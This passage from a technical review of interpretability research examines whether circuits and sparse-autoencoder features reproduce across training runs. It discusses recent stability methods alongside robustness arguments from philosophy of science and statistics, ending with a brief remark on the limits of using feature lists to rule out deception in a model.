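| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits also used 34% of the components instead of 70%.

But each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit would score 100% if it labeled every image a crocodile. The circuits are also far more accurate than the network they are supposed to explain. A circuit that is right 94% of the time where the full network is right 7% of the time does not faithfully describe what the network does with those images, even if it detects crocodiles well.

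Anani and colleagues checked whether the gains came only from averaging over many runs. They built circuits from every component that more than half of the same 1,000 runs had selected. These circuits were more accurate than the original ones but less accurate than the certified ones, so leaving out borderline components also helped. The benefit depends on the network, however, and on a vision transformer, certified and uncertified circuits were within about two percentage points of each other.

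In GPT-2 small, certified and uncertified IOI circuits both reached 100% accuracy on new prompts, but the certified ones needed 13% of the edges instead of 30%. This is probably the most useful result, because a smaller circuit that works equally well is easier to study. For the image classifiers, Anani and colleagues stored and reused the scores for each image, which kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

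### Keeping the features that reappear

An analyst can apply the same idea to SAEs by training several and keeping the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of up to 96 SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how likely each remaining feature was to reappear. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features most likely to reappear and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

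The new SAE explained nearly as much of the variance in GPT-2's activations as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to remove most unstable features from the selection.

Other ways to improve stability had clearer drawbacks. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE with about 62 active features had almost no unstable features (0.3%, against 9.8% for TopK with 64), but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Changing the loss to give more weight to directions where activations vary little also reduced instability, but made reconstruction substantially worse.

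Pooling had mixed effects on how useful the features were, as measured by a standard set of SAE tests. The pooled SAE was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656), and its features were easier to explain (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change what a classifier can detect (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

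The brief training also made some of the selected features less reproducible again. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction. If so, selecting only for stability would discard some useful directions.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, kept all the features instead. In their simpler method, they trained several SAEs from different random weights and averaged the reconstructions. They prove that this is equivalent to joining the dictionaries end to end and dividing each coefficient by the number of SAEs. In their other method, boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed.

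Joining dictionaries can raise agreement even if no single SAE becomes more stable. Suppose a feature has a 40% chance of appearing in any one SAE. The chance that it appears in at least one of eight SAEs is $1 - 0.6^8$, or about 98%, so two ensembles of eight would nearly always share it. A feature with a 2% chance would appear in only 15% of such ensembles.

Gadgil and colleagues report better reconstruction and stability from their ensembles than from single SAEs with the same total number of features. They also report better results at detecting concepts and removing misleading cues from a classifier. These are practical benefits, but an ensemble takes a lot of compute to train and gives the analyst many near-duplicate features to sort through. Unlike the pool of Gerasimov and colleagues, it also does not identify which features are reliable.

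### Anchoring features to the data

Archetypal SAEs are the clearest example of how hard it is to interpret an improvement in stability. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) first showed the usual instability. When they retrained TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2, matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

Their solution draws on archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. An ordinary SAE can place a feature direction anywhere in the activation space. An archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

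$$D = WA,$$

where the rows of $A$ are activations, the rows of $D$ are feature directions, and each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. The directions must therefore stay within the region that the data enclose, known as the convex hull. A relaxed version allows each direction to move a small distance outside it.

A smaller space of possible dictionaries should leave less room for runs to differ. Fel and colleagues report that their SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods, which are more stable than ordinary SAEs but reconstruct activations less well. The relaxed version also reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did.

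*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found another possible reason for the agreement, which is that every run started from the same dictionary. Using every activation would be impractical, so the method first runs k-means, which sorts the data into clusters and returns the average of each. These averages, called centroids, replace the individual activations in $A$. At the start of training, $W$ is set so that each feature direction equals one centroid. All the runs used the same centroids, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random directions.

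Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on activations from DINOv2 and Pythia-160M under four conditions to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. Distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so 0 means identical dictionaries. $R^2$ measures reconstruction, and 1 is perfect.

| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia distance | Pythia $R^2$ |
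|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal with the constraint removed, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The bottom two rows are identical because they come from the same calculation, programmed in two ways. Without its constraint, an archetypal SAE is a TopK SAE that starts from the centroids, so the match is not independent evidence. With the shared start in both cases, adding the constraint made the runs less similar and the reconstruction worse.

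Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts, keeping the same centroids, and tracked the distance from each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run. This distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens, but with ordinary TopK SAEs it reached about 0.17 over the same period. The constraint therefore seems to slow convergence between runs, at least in this setting.

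With the shared start, the distance between archetypal SAEs stayed at zero throughout this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.170 in the table. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, but the paper doesn't explain which of these caused the discrepancy.

Brzozowski and Chung raise a second problem, with cosine similarity itself. If the average activation is far from zero, all the centroids point in roughly the same direction, even when the differences between them are meaningful. The average cosine between two centroids was 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia, and both figures fell to about zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would have solved this problem, but their public code does not do so. It is unclear whether the published results came from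 that version of the code.

The ablation covers only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, without testing other settings. The archetypal constraint might work better elsewhere, though Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. For now, the shared start is the best explanation for most of the reported stability.

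Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs that started apart become more similar. Only stabilisation shows that training on the data leads the runs to a common answer. In their table, for example, starting ordinary SAEs from the same centroids cut the distance between runs on DINOv2 from 0.433 to 0.068 but did not improve reconstruction.

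A shared start can still help researchers refer to the same features in different experiments. The centroids also come from the data, so they are less arbitrary than random directions. Researchers could test this approach by computing new centroids for each run from a different sample of activations. If the trained SAEs still agreed, the agreement could not come from copying one set of starting directions.

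### Penalising large weights

A penalty on large weights pushes every run towards small weights, even when the runs start from different weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the SAE's loss. They also used tied initialisation, which starts each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, though the starting directions still differed between seeds. Because they fixed the length of every decoder direction, the penalty in practice affected only the encoder.

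In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, tied initialisation and the penalty worked better together than alone. About 2% of features matched across seeds with tied initialisation alone, and 3% with the penalty alone. With both, 22.5% of the features still in use matched.

On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of features that matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from less than 2% to about 35%. But these percentages count only live features, whose number fell from 16,384 to 1,699 in the setting with 40 features active at once. The number of matching features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller relative increase than the rise in their share.

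The SAEs without the penalty were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of their features had a counterpart when matched by decoder direction alone, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% did in SAEs half as wide on the same network. Some of the improvement from the penalty may therefore come from correcting a poor baseline.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the penalty made features better for steering the network's text. They sampled 300 live features from each SAE and tried each on three prompts. A language model judged steering successful in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

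The second total is smaller because 115 of the 300 features had no valid explanation, so the judge had nothing to compare the text with. If those features count as failures, the success rate is 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and chance could explain the difference from 6.3%. The penalty may leave some features that are better for steering, but it also leaves many without a valid explanation.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a more suitable dictionary size. Training ordinary SAEs with about 1,700 features would test this, but they leave that to future work. If those SAEs agreed across seeds as well as the penalized ones do, the penalty would mainly be a convenient way to choose the dictionary size.

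### Calculating the coefficients more carefully

An SAE's encoder has to estimate every coefficient in a single step, and its mistakes affect how the dictionary learns. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), finds the non-negative coefficients $a$ that minimise

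$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{\text{dec}}\,a - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1.$$

The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients, so ConSDL then recalculates the nonzero ones without it. It updates the dictionary and repeats the process with new activations. An extra loss term penalizes features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

Choi and colleagues first tested ConSDL on artificial data with known features. In the easiest setting, with 3,072 features, a ReLU SAE learned nearly the right directions, but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Optimising the coefficients without changing the dictionary raised this to 0.98. With 12,288 features, the SAE learned a poor dictionary, and optimising the coefficients raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17. ConSDL recovered the directions and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

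Across these tests, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. However, some settings were much harder than others, which would lower both agreement and recovery. The true features also occurred independently of each other, and the TopK SAEs could use the right number of them, so the tests leave out the conditions in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs prefer the wrong features.

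On two image models and two language models, ConSDL's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 across seeds. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The gain was larger for coefficients, which had an average correlation of 0.78 across seeds, 13.3% higher than the best alternative.

When Choi and colleagues removed the term that discourages similar features, the average cosine between runs on CLIP, an image model, rose from 0.78 to 0.85. But 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then near-duplicates, compared with one in the full method. If two runs both contain many copies of the same easily learned directions, the copies match each other and raise the average. An analyst who chose the version with the highest agreement would therefore get a dictionary with far fewer distinct features.

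ConSDL found about 9,000 features on CLIP that were consistent across seeds, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. Some were more specific than the ReLU SAE's features. For example, ConSDL had separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, while the ReLU SAE had one for beer bottles. But ConSDL was not consistently better at detecting concepts. With one feature per concept, it scored 0.52 on CLIP, against 0.49 for the best SAE, but with five features it scored 0.55 against 0.57. On the other models, it also scored close to ordinary SAEs or slightly below them.

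The extra optimisation is slow. For the widest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, and about 22 times as long to calculate the coefficients for new text.

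## Whether agreement is evidence that an explanation is right

When several explanations fit a network equally well, an analyst needs another reason to choose between them. One option is to trust the explanation that different runs and methods keep producing. Scientists often reason that if methods with little in common give the same answer, that answer is probably right, because otherwise the methods would all have to be wrong in the same way. Philosophers of science call this a robustness argument and have disagreed for decades about when it works.

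### Independent and shared errors

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, expressed the argument as a formula. If each of $m$ methods has a chance $p_0$ of going wrong, and they go wrong independently, the chance that all of them go wrong is $p_0^m$. With five methods and $p_0 = 0.3$, this chance is about 0.002. Wimsatt contrasted this with a chain of reasoning, in which a mistake at any step ruins the conclusion. A five-step chain with the same error rate would succeed 17% of the time.

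The formula gives the chance that all five methods are wrong, but the analyst wants to know how likely a claim is to be true when all five agree on it. That also depends on how often the methods report true claims and how plausible the claim was beforehand.

Suppose the claim is that a certain edge belongs to a circuit, and a run reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One report then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. As Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, these factors multiply if the reports are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Five agreeing runs then give

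$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 135.$$

The probability of a claim would rise from 10% to about 94%. If the five runs share every error, so that the other four always give the same result as the first, the factor stays at 2.67 and the probability rises only to 23%.

Most real cases fall between full independence and pure repetition. Suppose there is some chance that all five runs just repeat a single result, and that otherwise they are independent.

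| Chance that the runs repeat one report | Factor from five agreeing runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 135 |
| 1% | 61 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 50% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.7 |

Even a 10% chance that the runs are not independent removes most of the benefit of agreement. The factor by which agreement raises the odds that a claim is true then peaks at about 12 with four runs and falls to 5.9 with ten and 3.0 with twenty. Independent runs would each miss a true claim 20% of the time, so twenty reports with no misses suggest that the runs are not independent. Near-perfect agreement across many runs is therefore a reason to check what they have in common.

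Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which occurs when researchers wrongly assume their methods are independent. Stegenga and Menon give the example of the mesosome, a new structure that researchers saw inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s using both light and electron microscopes. Biochemists purified it and tried to work out its function. But the microscope studies shared a technique for preparing samples, and most scientists now think mesosomes were an artifact.

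A conclusion can still be right when all the evidence for it shares a possible source of error. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA can transform one type of bacteria into another. They were right, although critics reasonably pointed out that all six depended on the same purification method, which might have left traces of protein in the samples.

Even when two pieces of evidence come from unrelated sources, each can support a hypothesis alone while the two together count against it. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder case in which half the suspects live in La Jolla. The murderer has blond hair and type A blood, and each trait occurs in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others. Each trait alone makes it more likely that the murderer lives in La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others,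 so the two traits together make it less likely. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived. Still, to combine evidence correctly, a researcher has to know how often the pieces occur together under each hypothesis, and researchers seldom know this.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that agreeing results are valuable when each one rules out an explanation that the earlier ones had not, and that independence is the wrong thing to look for. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. Grains from other plants moved too, so the unusual shape of the first ones was not the cause. Powdered minerals also moved, which ruled out a life force. These experiments had most of their set-up in common and could easily have shared errors, but they were still valuable because each one eliminated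 another explanation.

On Schupbach's account, another agreeing result is useful if the favoured explanation makes it very likely and a surviving rival makes it very unlikely. An SAE feature can serve as an example. Suppose an analyst gives three explanations of the feature these probabilities:

- The network uses this direction (50%).
- The feature is an accident of the SAE's starting weights (30%).
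- The SAE may use too few features at once, so it has mixed two concepts (20%).

The analyst retrains the SAE with a new seed, and the feature returns. For simplicity, this example assumes that the first and third explanations guarantee this result and the second rules it out. The probability of the first explanation rises from 50% to 0.5/0.7 = 71%, but that of the third also rises, from 20% to 29%. Another hundred seeds would change neither figure, because the feature would return every time under both explanations, so each new seed has a Bayes factor of 1 between them. Retraining with a different sparsity limit might distinguish them.

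This account suits interpretability better than one that requires independence, since every method studies the same network and many use the same prompts. Its main weakness is that analysts can only test the rival explanations they have thought of. Schupbach's derivation includes a catch-all for every other explanation, and agreement can make that catch-all more probable, just as it did for the third explanation here.

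### What each kind of rerun can rule out

The value of agreement between runs therefore depends on what differed between them.

| What changes | What agreement helps rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| SAE seed | An accident of the starting weights | A preference built into the loss, width or sparsity limit |
| Prompts from the same templates | An accident of sampling | A mechanism that only these templates engage |
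| EAP variant | An error in how one variant averages slopes | An error common to all gradient estimates |
| Discovery method | An error specific to gradients or to greedy search | An effect of the shared prompts, metric or ablation |

Even the first row applies only if the starting weights differ. When archetypal SAEs began from the same centroids, agreement between seeds could not rule out an effect of the starting point.

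EAP variants often return different circuits. Where they agree on including an edge, that agreement deserves some weight, but agreement on excluding an edge may be no evidence that it is unimportant. If two edges back each other up, every variant can give both a low score. Five variants could then all score an edge low whether the network ignores it or has a backup for it. If each variant is equally likely to score it low in both cases, the combined Bayes factor is 1.

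ACDC is more useful here because it would keep one of the pair. But methods as different as ACDC and EAP can still use the same ablation. In the compiled Tracr model that outputs proportions, all three algorithms left out the edge carrying positional information because they all used resample ablation. A fourth algorithm using resample ablation would probably have left it out too.

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones in a language model whose circuits are unknown. Researchers could estimate them in compiled networks by counting how often each method includes true and false edges, and how often two methods make the same mistake. The estimates might not hold for trained networks, but they would show which pairs of methods tend to make the same mistakes in compiled ones.

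A more basic objection comes from a debate about models in biology. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying a problem with several simplified models and trusting a result if it followed from all of them. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that the models aren't independent, because they share a core biological assumption. They also argued that deriving a result in several ways provides no new evidence about the world.

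Only some reruns produce new data about the network. Running the network on new prompts or ablating it in a new way does, because each is a new experiment. Retraining an SAE on the same stored activations only shows what else the training procedure might have produced from the same data. This can reveal that a result depended on the random seed, but it adds no new observation of the network.

Lehtinen, a philosopher of science, accepts that Orzack and Sober are right about direct evidence but argues that a robust result can gain support indirectly, through evidence for other results of the same models. In a 2026 paper, Lehtinen adds that robustness strengthens these indirect links but does not by itself make a result highly probable. By analogy, a stable SAE feature would gain support if experiments confirmed other predictions based on the same dictionary, such as the effects of removing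 the dictionary's features. Harris is more sceptical in *The Epistemic Value of Independent Lies* (2021), which describes as misleading the intuition that agreement among models would be a remarkable coincidence if their conclusion were false.

### Two precedents from statistics

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with more precise tools. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability Selection*, wanted to find the few relevant variables among a large number of candidates. Their method draws many random subsamples, each containing half the data, and runs a selection algorithm on every one. It then keeps the variables that the algorithm selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the subsamples, where $\pi$ is above one half. If there are $p$ candidates and the algorithm selects $q$ per subsample on average, the expected number of irrelevant variables $V$ in the final set satisfies

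$$E[V] \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

The bound looks encouraging for circuits. If an algorithm selects 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges per run and the analyst keeps those found in at least 90% of runs, the final circuit would contain at most $(1/0.8) \times (10{,}000/32{,}491) \approx 0.38$ false edges on average.

However, the proof requires that the algorithm be at least as good as random guessing and that the irrelevant variables be exchangeable, which implies that the algorithm is equally likely to select any of them. Circuit discovery probably violates the second condition. For example, EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks in the Gemma-2 models, so it might be much more likely to select an irrelevant edge into an MLP block than one into an attention head.

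An algorithm that always picked the first 100 edges alphabetically would get all of them past the 90% threshold, even if nearly all were irrelevant. In 2013, Shah and Samworth derived a related bound that doesn't assume exchangeability, but it concerns reproducibility rather than correctness, because it limits how many variables that the algorithm rarely selects can pass the threshold, whether or not they are relevant.

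Circuits also lack a clear equivalent of an irrelevant variable, which in a regression is one with a coefficient of exactly zero. Ablating almost any edge in a language model probably changes the output a little, so the analyst has to decide how small an effect must be to count as zero.

The second precedent is clustering, where analysts have often used stability to choose the number of clusters. They try several numbers on repeated samples and prefer the one that gives the most consistent groups. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) analysed algorithms that find the lowest value of their objective. They showed that, with enough data, such an algorithm's stability depends on whether only one clustering achieves that value, and that the number of real clusters does not determine stability.

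Suppose the data form three tight clusters of equal size, at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and the analyst runs k-means with the number of clusters set to two. The algorithm has to merge two neighbouring clusters. Merging the first two puts each of their points 2 units from the new centre, for a squared error of 4 per point, while merging the last two gives 9 per point. Every large sample therefore leads to the same wrong answer. If the third cluster is at 8 instead, both mergers give an error of 4 per point, and small differences between samples determine which pair is merged. Two is the wrong number of clusters in both cases, but a stability check detects this only in the second, where the distances happen to be equal.

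Some SAEs mix features because they are only allowed to use too few at once. These SAEs resemble the first case if different seeds mix the features in the same way. The parallel isn't exact, because SAE training can also get stuck in local minima, so an unstable SAE might have a unique best dictionary that training rarely finds.

### Whether to demand consistency

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes recent calls for interpretability claims to be both falsifiable and reproducible. Researchers disagree about how much requiring reproducibility can achieve.

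Song and colleagues want SAE developers to report consistency across seeds as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. Their practical case is strong. Reconstruction keeps improving as an SAE uses more features at once, so it can't be used to choose the best level of sparsity. Researchers also reuse each other's SAEs, and results about steering or ablating a feature may depend on the seed if the feature appears in few other runs. Song and colleagues don't demand a second run in every project. Someone applying an SAE once might reasonably use the compute for longer training, as long as they acknowledge the missing check.

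They also argue that agreement between runs can stand in for agreement with the true features when nobody knows what those are. This is a much stronger claim. Part of the support comes from a theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly with at most $k$ features. If different sets of $k$ or fewer coefficients always produce different activations, two such dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features, given suitable data. The theorem's set of suitable data has

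$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

points for a dictionary of $n$ features. With $n = 16{,}384$ and $k = 20$, that is about $10^{133}$. Fewer points might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Song and colleagues accept that high agreement on a real language model is only empirical evidence of consistency, not a proof that the features are identifiable.

Their other support comes from artificial data with 16 true features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs. During training, agreement between runs rose and fell with the match to the true features. The TopK result is good evidence that runs can both agree and be right. The ReLU result is much weaker evidence, because random directions in so few dimensions would score about 0.6. Like the artificial tests of ConSDL, the experiment left out the correlations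 and tight limits that can favor a wrong dictionary.

Song and colleagues themselves say that consistency is "not a substitute for faithfulness" and warn that it could give flawed explanations unwarranted authority. They are also concerned that it favours common patterns. Features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may vary more between runs, so an analyst who keeps only stable features could discard them. This is a serious problem for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

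Paulo and Belrose conclude from the differences between seeds that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model really uses. They think of feature discovery as finding useful ways to divide that space into categories, which can be divided further. On this view, two SAEs can differ and both be accurate, like maps of postcodes and school districts. Which one is better depends on what someone wants to know.

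The existing results do not settle the disagreement. Song and colleagues got high agreement with TopK SAEs, but a preference built into the method could also produce that agreement, so it doesn't show that the features are the model's own. Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap, which they attribute to the many local minima of the SAE loss. That explanation leaves open whether a better training method would find a single best dictionary, and whether such a dictionary would describe the model correctly.

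Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish what a method can recover consistently from what exists in the model. They want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations fit the evidence equally well (an equivalence class). More evidence of the same kind can identify the class but not the right explanation within it.

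Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up all suggest that they are the same. More tests like these would not help, but a magnet would reveal the difference immediately. Similarly, several circuit methods might agree on a circuit because none of them uses the intervention that would distinguish it from a rival.

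Joshi and colleagues also compared claims with evidence in 50 interpretability papers. Of 186 claims, roughly half could be read as stronger than the methods justified. For example, a paper might show that patching a set of components changes the output, then call the set "the circuit". The count depends on how strictly one reads words such as "encodes". They attribute the mismatch to immature terminology rather than unreliable findings. Still, agreement between runs can make the problem worse if readers assume that a reproducible circuit is the only one.

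Their argument also applies to anyone who cares only about usefulness. A decomposition that works on one test may fail under new conditions if the test could not distinguish it from alternatives that would behave differently there. They point to classifiers built on SAE features, which have failed when the data changed. People who want SAEs only to be useful therefore still need to ask which explanations the evidence has ruled out.

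### What disagreement refutes

If agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, the same may be true of disagreement. In the earlier example, a run reported a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3. A run that fails to report the claim therefore multiplies its odds by 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. If three of five independent runs report it and two don't, the combined factor is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^3 \left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 1.5,$$

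which leaves the odds almost where they started.

A feature's absence from a run is much weaker evidence against it when the method usually misses real features. Suppose an SAE has a 5% chance of learning a certain feature if the network uses it, and a 1% chance of producing the same direction if the network doesn't. The feature's absence from a run then multiplies the odds that it is real by only 0.95/0.99 = 0.96, while its presence multiplies them by 5. A feature that appears in one run out of twenty could easily be real, and its low reappearance rate might only reflect how hard it is to learn.

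Runs can also disagree when each is nearly right. In another artificial experiment by Song and colleagues, SAEs had 160 features to represent 80 true ones. Each SAE recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77. Because the SAEs had so many spare features, several could match the same true feature, and different runs learned different sets. An analyst who saw only the 0.77 would underestimate how well each run had recovered the true features.

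Disagreement counts strongly against claims of uniqueness. If two circuits with different edges both reproduce a behaviour under the same test, neither can be the only circuit that does so, though each might still be sufficient. To find out which one the full network relies on, if either, the analyst would have to test them with interventions for which they predict different results.

When two methods estimate the same quantity, as EAP and EAP-IG do, disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. It can also help researchers find the cause of the error. Wimsatt's procedure includes explaining any disagreements, and he suggests using them to recalibrate instruments. In a review of the philosophical debate, Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that a fragile result can be more informative than a robust one. For example, Schupbach recounts that scientists recognised mesosomes as artifacts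 when they found that the structures appeared with only some methods of preparing samples. Similarly, if a circuit vanished under one particular ablation, an analyst would have a clue about what the original result depended on.

How much disagreement matters also depends on how the explanation will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a binary classifier can work even if two methods describe the activation space with different directions, as long as a linear boundary still separates the categories. Steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual ones. Two SAEs that share a subspace but few features might therefore be interchangeable for steering but not for editing.

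The most demanding use of discovered features is to show that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose describe a hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. Disagreement between seeds undermines this plan even if every feature found so far is real. Many features that appear in only one run have clear explanations, so any single SAE probably misses some meaningful ones. Failing to find a deception feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.
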